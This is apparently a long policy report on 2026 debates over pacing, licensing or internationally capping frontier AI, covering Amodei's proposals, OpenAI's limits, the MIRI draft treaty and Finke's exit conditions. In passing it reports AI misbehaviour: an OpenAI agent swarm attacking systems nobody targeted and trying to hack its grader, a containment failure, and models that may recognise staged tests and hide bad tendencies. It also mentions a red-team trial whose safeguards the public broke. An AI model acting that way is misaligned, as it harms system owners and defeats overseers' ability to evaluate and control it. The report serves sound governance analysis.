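| Disclosure, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Support |
| Liability | Useful, but causes are hard to prove and lawsuits may deter development |
| Voluntary testing before release | A mild intervention that could give defenders time |
| Chip export controls | An example of nonproliferation in 2025; "modest" in 2026, but weak against misuse |
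| Licences for developers, bans on open-weight models | Oppose |

They justify the last row partly by saying that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. This goes too far, given how few companies make advanced chips. Their point about timing is stronger. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best models by a few months at most, so restricting the best models would gain only that much time.

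A few months is also very little time to build resilience, and here the two halves of their case conflict. If organisations take years or decades to absorb a new technology, a small hospital will be slow to adopt AI-assisted defence, while attackers get the same abilities almost at once. The pair propose public money for testing such systems and rewards for people who report flaws in them. But they admit that the US government is bad at this sort of work, which requires legislation, funding and coordination among many agencies.

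### Faster progress and automated research

AI progress sped up in 2026, and AI now does a growing share of the leading developers' research. If this leads to superintelligence within a few years, society will not have decades to adapt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) why he expects superintelligence by 2030. Adoption is also fastest inside AI companies, where researchers can start using a new model as soon as it is trained.

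In his July keynote, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. The 2025 essay had called gradual automation of AI research more likely, so he has given the exception more prominence without abandoning the claim. He was still presenting the view in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

Narayanan replies that recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence do not imply one another. A company might automate the search for faster and cheaper models, because a computer can score each attempt, without matching the creativity of researchers worldwide. A cancer drug designed by AI would still have to go through clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. He thinks current models could transform the economy without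 further improvement, but over a couple of decades.

He and Kapoor also helped test whether AI can do open-ended research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, answered criticism by adding caveats, and spent less than half of their budget for model use.

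Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Several of the mathematical results described earlier came after the test. They don't refute it, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a research direction is promising. But they make it harder to accept Narayanan's remark in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity.

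The pair's other reply is that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of software engineering. Making that third a hundred times faster makes the whole job only about 1.5 times faster. But if AI can speed up 90% of the work by the same factor, the whole job becomes about nine times faster, and at 99% it becomes about 50 times faster. The reply holds only if a sizeable part of AI research resists automation, and developers are trying hard to automate it.

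Bottlenecks in the wider economy are also less reassuring about safety than about jobs. A cancer drug has to wait for trials, but a model can become superhuman at hacking without any such delay. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. They expect that an AI system will have to perform reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. But while a new model is still inside a developer, the main barrier between it and the outside world is the developer's own containment, which failed at OpenAI in September.

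### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction clearly failed, it would undermine their claim that people already perform such tasks about as well as possible. They could still dispute some apparent failures, because they haven't decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

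If AI were rapidly adopted in high-stakes work before regulators could respond, that would contradict the argument from slow adoption. Agents that regularly produced good open-ended research would remove one of the bottlenecks this view relies on. If attackers had a lasting advantage even though defenders had the same models, resilience would be failing to do what it is meant to do.

Some of this evidence might come too late to use. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Ege Erdil, the more sceptical of the two debaters, gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Spread over about two years, that is roughly 10% a year, twice the highest rate in the earlier table of survival chances. Narayanan and Kapoor would call the figure a personal guess with no record of similar events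 behind it, and they have a point. But their advice to stay ready to change course requires someone who can see a discontinuity coming inside a company, and a government with the legal power to act on the warning. The transparency rules they support would help with the first, but for the second, legislators would probably have to pass in advance some of the laws that the pair call extraordinary.

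## The view that governance should slow AI down to buy time

People who hold the second position doubt that slow adoption will give regulators time, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They want companies and governments to deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities while safety research and oversight catch up, which they call pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. Pacing in this sense delays dangerous AI but sets no permanent ceiling, so it needs a transitional regime.

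### What the employees asked for

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among them. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development across the whole frontier.

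*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the staff wanted the option to slow AI down in case it was needed later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed their statement, which committed neither company to delay anything.

The signatories turned to government because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Parekh, Amodei has written that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that stopped for three months could lose its lead and some of its customers and staff, yet barely reduce the danger, because its rivals would build equally dangerous models on their original schedule. If all the developers stopped together, none would lose its place, and those models would arrive later. So a company can sincerely want a joint slowdown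 and still refuse to start one, especially if it cannot check that the others have slowed too.

This argument is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to slow down at all. And it doesn't rule out short pauses, since OpenAI stopped some of its work in September without waiting for its rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to accept that a company can act alone. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki thinks OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself if it must, but that safety standards need wider enforcement, including international coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that companies should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

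### Why a slowdown might help now

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for a slowdown. Two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work, and some sacrificed themselves for the group. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

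He saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in an open letter. He thought nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct, so he now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

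This is a good reason to think that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, would gain more from an extra year now than in 2023. It is a weaker reason for having dismissed a pause altogether. The employees complained in July that the world lacks the governance tools to slow AI down. Governments could have used 2023 to train auditors, draft laws and work out how to track chips, since none of this required powerful models.

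Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others.

2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law can treat an agreement among rivals to hold back products as a cartel.

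3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

The first two steps could buy time, but how much depends heavily on the third. Parekh reports Amodei as saying that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If democracies alone slowed down for a year or two, they would use up that lead unless export controls also held China back. Amodei says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the US lead, which is plausible for a delay of a few months but much less so for two years. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* had already responded to his June proposals by arguing that one coalition can't govern risks on the scale he describes. It recommended that a body with wider legitimacy, working alongside the United Nations, have the power to certify and restrict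 the most dangerous systems.

### Five principles for legislation

In his November sequel Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law. He still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes that developers can build it safely. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes what the law would require of companies at or near the frontier:

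1. Developers assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release, and disclose serious incidents.

2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test models, and the government can block training as well as release, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

3. Every such company admits embedded evaluators.

4. Developers observe the waiting period described earlier, set at 60 to 90 days.

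5. A qualified agency blocks models that reach capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period got most of the attention, including headlines in outlets such as The Straits Times, but it can't provide most of the time Amodei wants. The forecasts described earlier suggest that a wait of about that length would delay the most dangerous stages of AI progress by two to four months, while he hopes for one or two years.

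The rest would have to come from the fifth principle. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows it down. Parekh notes that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. The drawback of thresholds is that nobody can predict how much time they would buy. They would delay no one if every developer's safeguards kept up with its models, but could stop progress for many years if nobody knew how to make adequate safeguards.

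### OpenAI's loosening limits

By October some people in the industry were discussing limits on how smart models may become, as well as on the speed of development. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) described this emerging push in a report from a conference in Berkeley. OpenAI published its own version on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's sequel.

Altman and Brockman want to continue building smarter AI, and OpenAI presents human empowerment as the reason both to build it and to limit it. The shared limits they propose would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They would not rely on alignment alone because, even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits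 on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

They give no figure for the first limit, although Constantin reports that they want it to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of capability. Without a checker, each developer would judge for itself whether its monitoring still worked. A cautious developer could also still fall behind a careless one if there were no penalty, which Altman and Brockman say shared rules should prevent. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes called the OpenAI post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

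That criticism is too harsh for a document that OpenAI offers as a starting point. Standards often begin as principles, and Altman has elsewhere supported some of the mechanisms it lacks. In September he backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, and told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt common standards. But Downes is right that the November proposal doesn't yet forbid any particular model.

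### What ends each stage of restraint

Both proposals let developers move on in stages. They differ in what has to happen before the next stage begins.

| Restraint | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days have passed | The law sets the date, and an agency can extend it |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | The developer's safety and security match the model's capabilities | A qualified agency |
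| OpenAI's evolving limits | Safeguards are sufficient for the next threshold; limits also loosen as human abilities grow | Not specified |

A waiting period is the easiest of the three to enforce because it depends only on the date. For the same reason, it gives the weakest protection. Unless the agency steps in, a developer may use its model on day 91 even if the tests were alarming or unfinished. Amodei's thresholds and OpenAI's limits both depend on evidence of safety, which is the right thing to wait for but much harder to judge.

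OpenAI's restraint could last longer than Amodei's. Under his fifth principle, a developer may proceed once it has made a model safe and secure enough. By Altman and Brockman's reasoning, that might not be sufficient, because a system could have exactly the intended aims and still be so far beyond human abilities that people could not control it. Some limit would then remain after alignment research succeeded, until human abilities caught up or people decided to accept a wider gap. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how wide the gap may be.

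Defining the limit by human abilities could also weaken it. If "people" includes people working with AI assistants, each better assistant would make people more capable and so raise the ceiling for the next model. A regulator could avoid this by measuring people without AI, or with the tools of a fixed year, as Genewein and colleagues did in their definition of superintelligence.

### Whether the companies should set the pace

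Dave Karpf, who studies the internet and politics at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry design its own restraints. When Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they hinder it.

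Karpf applies the point to embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, and an evaluator a company invites in has neither advantage. Pay makes matters worse, because evaluators who earn as much as Anthropic's engineers get the money from people who are deeply invested in Anthropic, and those who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

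Others have made similar complaints. Scientific American noted that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public, and that sceptics see such announcements as business strategy. Mowshowitz, who is far more worried about superintelligence than Karpf is, also criticises the company. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread through a "race to the top", as rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to do the same, and that its safety practices are still far from adequate.

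Karpf wrote before the November sequel, which answers part of his objection. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, and he wants an agency to have the power to stop a training run. A company could not revise those rules at will. A levy on developers could also ease the problem of pay by funding competitive salaries without letting any company choose its own evaluators. A cooling-off period could slow evaluators' moves to companies they have evaluated. US law already bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave their agency, from taking a job at a bank they supervised.

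Whether the rules would favour Anthropic is less clear. Capability thresholds would stop the leading developer first, because it would reach them first, and its rivals would have a chance to catch up. A waiting period that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the developers' current ranking, which suits whoever is ahead. Anthropic would also have to change less than its rivals to comply with rules modelled on what it already does. These effects don't make the rules bad, but they are a reason for legislators to get their definitions and exemptions from someone with no stake in them.

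Karpf would rely more on the state. He mentions the argument of Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already enforce the law against AI companies much more aggressively. That would help with harm to consumers, but less with a model that escapes during training, when there may be no customer to protect. The state also has to be willing to act. Parekh recalls that several rival chief executives backed the September plan within hours, and then "Washington called it a hoax". While the government holds that attitude, the practical alternative to company-led restraint may be no restraint. This supports accepting voluntary steps for now, but not as a substitute for law.

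### Whether a slowdown only postpones the danger

Delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. Suppose crossing some capability threshold carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. A developer that waits two years without any progress on safety still runs a 20% risk when it crosses. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by a quarter each year, two years bring it down to about 11%, which is much lower but still alarming. Getting below 1% at that rate takes eleven years. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the risk or the rate.

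A slowdown that ends on a fixed date accepts whatever risk remains on that date. One that ends only when the risk is low enough avoids this, but may have to last much longer than its designers expected. A regime with a 5% chance of failing each year has only a 57% chance of surviving eleven years. People who favour a transitional regime can't ignore durability if its ending depends on research that might take a decade.

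Amodei's fifth principle at least outlines a stopping rule, because it would block a model whose safety had not kept up. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That second assurance is weak, because he doesn't say there what evidence would persuade him, and the people deciding would have a great deal of money at stake. If the employees were right in July about competition, a company that stopped alone would merely hand the lead to its rivals.

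A deeper difficulty is that evidence about alignment may become less reliable while everyone waits for it. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher welcomes outside oversight and coordination but argues that pacing will not adequately limit the long-term risk. Training gives models goals that nobody intended, and they sometimes do extreme things to achieve them. A model able to overpower humanity would have many more ways to pursue such goals. Its good behaviour under human control would be little guide to what it would do otherwise, because capable models increasingly understand their situation and can recognise staged temptations to misbehave. Scores on alignment tests would still keep rising, as they do on every other benchmark. The researcher suspects that models may already be close to the level of capability at which such evidence stops being trustworthy. If so, developers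 also can't safely rely on better models to solve the problem, since the models' advice might be biased too.

Repeated testing would make it more likely that an unsafe model passes. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe model with probability *f*, and a developer submits *n* unsafe versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ when the results are independent. With a 5% error rate and ten versions, that is about 40%. An agency could reduce this risk by counting failed attempts and requiring the developer to explain what changed between versions. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to check those explanations.

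Supporters of pacing have two reasonable replies. First, there is evidence beyond tests of behaviour. Researchers can try to examine a model's internal workings, and evaluators who watch the training process may see how a bad tendency arises before the model learns to hide it. Second, time is useful for more than alignment research. The July signatories also wanted it for security and oversight. Companies can use it to protect model weights better, and governments can use it to negotiate, whether or not anyone learns to read a model's intentions.

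The OpenAI researcher's argument strengthens the case for slowing down soon. If the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much, and future models will be too aware of being watched, then the period in between is unusually valuable and worth extending. But the argument also weakens the case for ever lifting the restraint, because the evidence meant to justify lifting it would be least reliable when the stakes were highest. The researcher thinks keeping AI below the level at which it could escape human control would be a hard but not impossible coordination problem, provided everyone on earth agreed it was necessary.

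## The view that only an enforced international limit would last

Some people would solve that coordination problem with a treaty. They think superintelligence would probably end in disaster whoever built it, so a limit protects nobody unless it applies everywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, holds the strongest form of this view. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty written by its staff, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty.

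### Why holding back alone would fail

The employees who signed July's statement said that no company or country could easily slow down alone. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped while other countries continued, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates measure the time needed to catch up, not to reach superintelligence, and followers might slow down once they had no leader to copy. Even so, it would be hard for those factors to extend a six-month delay to several decades.

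The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reaches the same conclusion in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He lists four ways an AI race can end: the racers stop, by agreement or under force; one wins and stops the rest; they destroy each other's ability to race; or several build superintelligence at about the same time. He doubts that anyone could win peacefully, because nuclear-armed rivals who saw a winner emerging would try to steal or sabotage its project. He expects the last outcome to leave either AI systems in control or hostile powers with extremely dangerous weapons. That leaves an agreement to stop as the remaining option. The list omits a race that ends because progress slows, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

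Developers can escape a national ban by moving abroad, and a treaty based on goodwill would not be much better. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some governments might go ahead with development even if most understood the danger. It therefore calls for monitoring and strict enforcement.

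### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty with fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and would be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would set detailed rules, which either country could veto. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

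The main limits apply to training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, unless specially exempted |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

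These limits are very strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the compute that would trigger Anthropic's proposed reporting duties. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because they wanted a safety margin in case algorithms improve.

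Inspectors can't check training runs unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility, where monitors could check how it was used. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone who stayed just below the limit could train a small model unnoticed, but would need years to train a banned one. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Officials would find the largest sites from satellite images and electricity use, and smaller ones from sales records, inspections and informants. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

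The most unusual article restricts research, to stop better algorithms from undermining the limits on compute. Some improvements come suddenly, as when the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. The draft restricts work on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from publishing or teaching the prohibited parts of this work. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only around 5,000 technical staff, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

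People could keep using existing chatbots and train small models freely. Developers could still build AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or driving cars, and the technical body could exempt some of this work from the compute ban. Companies would mainly lose the next generation of general-purpose models.

Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb the data centres of anyone trying to build superintelligence, including a country that had never joined. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but first it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

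### How long the draft could work

Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They want it to last as long as necessary, potentially decades, but acknowledge that it might not. A member could run a secret project, an outsider could catch up, or someone could find a kind of AI that needs few chips. Leaders might then have to choose between risking that a secret project succeeds and taking the risk of abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. The political will for the agreement is also missing, as Scher and colleagues repeated when a conference published the paper in July 2026.

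Another of their worries has become more serious in the past year. The draft treaty controls the training of new models much more tightly than the use of existing ones. In August 2025 its designers thought existing models were not clearly capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through use alone. Now that AI helps build its successors, a treaty would have to stop people from using current models for banned research, either by monitoring their requests or by switching off the best models. Scher and colleagues had warned that delay would make more invasive controls necessary. This change supports their call for urgency, but it also means the 2025 text is probably no longer sufficient.

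The agreement also can't force either superpower to join. Aguirre writes that China and the United States must each decide independently not to build superintelligence, and that the record of preventing major powers from developing technologies they badly want "isn't great". He thinks a treaty helps two governments trust each other when both already want to stop.

### Capable tools without superintelligence

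Aguirre would start with a training cap of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. He would also limit a finished system to 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do, so that it couldn't work too fast for people to supervise.

His method of counting closes one of the gaps described earlier, because a model's total would include the compute used to train any other model whose answers it learned from. The 40-employee firm that copied Tern would have to add Tern's 6 × 10²⁶ operations to its own 5 × 10²⁴, and the total would be far above his reporting threshold of 10²⁵.

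Below the caps, Aguirre worries most about systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence. A system that lacks one of these can still be a useful tool. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a program that only answers questions can be general and intelligent without acting by itself. Developers of systems with all three would be strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence. The most capable systems would also need licences, and their developers would have to provide safety guarantees before training began.

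He thinks such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. Cures for some diseases would take longer without superintelligence, which he considers a real drawback. But people can build superintelligence later, whereas they may not be able to undo a mistake.

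Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to make a very general and capable tool that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous system. Companies have since built many autonomous agents, and powerful AI as defined at the start of this report arguably has all three of his properties. His rules could now require companies to restrict products they already sell, which is much harder politically than stopping them from building something new.

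### A permanent limit or a conditional one

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its website shows 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. Like Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute contrasted superintelligence with AI tools, which it said could help people flourish.

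All three proposals would allow the limits to be lifted under certain conditions. The MIRI draft has no expiry date, but Scher and colleagues would consider lifting its restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success and agreed on methods that work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the AI. Aguirre leaves open a later decision to go beyond the limit, with strong safety guarantees and after a global discussion, though he is sometimes cited as wanting a permanent ban.

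A conditional limit could still be permanent. Aguirre compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. If he is right, scientists will never agree that anyone can build one "controllably", and the ban will remain until people decide to trust machines they can't control. Someone who sees control as an unsolved engineering problem might expect the same conditions to be met in twenty years. People with either view can sign the statement, which probably helped it attract such a varied group of signatories, but they would disagree when someone had to judge whether the conditions had been met.

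### How such an agreement should end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich, addresses that problem. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap training compute, while some countries outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI. In this scenario, members can't switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

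Finke first examined eight arms-control and environmental regimes. Their exit terms vary widely:

| Regime | Planned duration | Notice required to leave | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I (nuclear arms) | 15 years, extendable by five | 6 months | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
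| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | No end date | 1 year, after the first three | United States, twice |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol (ozone) | No end date | 1 year, after the first four | None |

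Finke gives the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X requires only three. The mistake doesn't affect the main finding that none of the eight regimes specifies what would have to be achieved for it to end. Their exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave early. An AI agreement that ended once the danger had passed would therefore need a kind of clause that none of these regimes has.

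Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition is met only when the risk really has fallen, even if companies try to game it.

2. Sovereignty: governments keep enough freedom to change their minds that they are willing to join and comply.

3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.

4. Precedent: a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty.

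No candidate does well on all four. The accuracy ratings below are Finke's.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | The limit could outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | Developers can spend the time preparing to race again |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Countries may dispute whether a withdrawal is legitimate |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Safety under the limit is weak evidence of safety without it |
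| A joint global AI project | Medium | The project could become very powerful itself |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Experts don't agree on how to measure it |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Members may never agree on them |

Preparedness means both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. Paying people to try to break a model's safeguards can measure part of it. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying, and none obtained harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limit on the basis of the first result would have been premature.

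Finke models the recommendation on the ozone regime, in which countries agreed in 1985 to study ozone depletion and adopted binding limits two years later. The AI agreement would instead impose limits on the first day and leave the exit conditions for later. A new organisation would have five years to propose those conditions, which would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

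In the meantime, a member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which an outsider has enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The members need to be free to act before the outsider can overtake them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period should be no longer than that. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

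The derivation works only for a cap near the frontier. The MIRI draft sets a much lower limit, and 10,000 H100s could complete a training run banned under it in little more than a day. An outsider might already have that many. The two notice periods serve opposite purposes. Finke wants members to be able to respond quickly to an outsider, and would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. Scher and colleagues treat the departing country as the likely danger, so they require a year's notice and the removal of that country's chips.

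The five-year deadline is harder to defend. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. The limit would then end even if no one had shown that the risk had fallen, although accuracy is Finke's most important criterion. The MIRI draft keeps the limits in place until both superpowers agree to loosen them. That is safer if the danger persists, but governments may be less willing to sign an agreement they can't easily leave.

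### The danger of a powerful enforcer

An organisation able to stop AI development anywhere might abuse that power, or someone might take control of the organisation. Finke raises a version of this problem for a global AI project, which could become so powerful compared with any one country that governments would hesitate to create it.

The MIRI draft keeps the new organisation fairly weak, with no army and a reliance mainly on members' intelligence services. The United States and China would hold the power. Both must approve a surprise inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. They could also amend the treaty without the other members' consent. The council would review every military strike, but it acts only by consensus, so a superpower could veto any penalty for its own attack. The draft forbids strikes aimed at annexation or regime change and requires the attacker to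 publish its reasons, but these rules would do little to restrain a superpower acting in bad faith.

The main reply is that power would be even more concentrated without an agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence, if anyone did. They think tracking AI chips and researchers would threaten freedom less than that, and they note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. This is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would see a large new surveillance system with very little benefit.

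Better design could reduce the danger on either view. Aguirre suggests that chips report how much computing they do without revealing users' data, and that several authorities share control over them. If a chip needed regular permission from any three of five governments, no single government could shut it down, because three would have to refuse. But three governments acting together could keep a dangerous project running. If the chip needed permission from all five, any one could stop a dangerous project, but it could also threaten to shut down the others' data centres for unrelated reasons.

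## The view that no limit will hold, or that none should be permanent

Shared control over chips helps only if governments still want the limit years after they agree to it. Some people who hold the fourth position doubt that they would, because they think competition would break any limit on AI capabilities. Others think a limit might well last, but hope it doesn't because they think it would do great harm.

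The two claims are in tension, because no one needs to fear a permanent ban if any ban is sure to collapse. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher and author of the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, makes both claims but treats them as alternatives. She thinks a global pause would probably fail, and that if it didn't, the power needed to enforce it would itself be dangerous.

### Why cheating might always pay

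*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that a pause in AI development requires four conditions, and that none of them holds:

1. The contest between rivals continues indefinitely.

2. Each side can check that the other is complying.

3. Pausing is the rational choice for a government that looks after itself.

4. Uncertainty favours caution.

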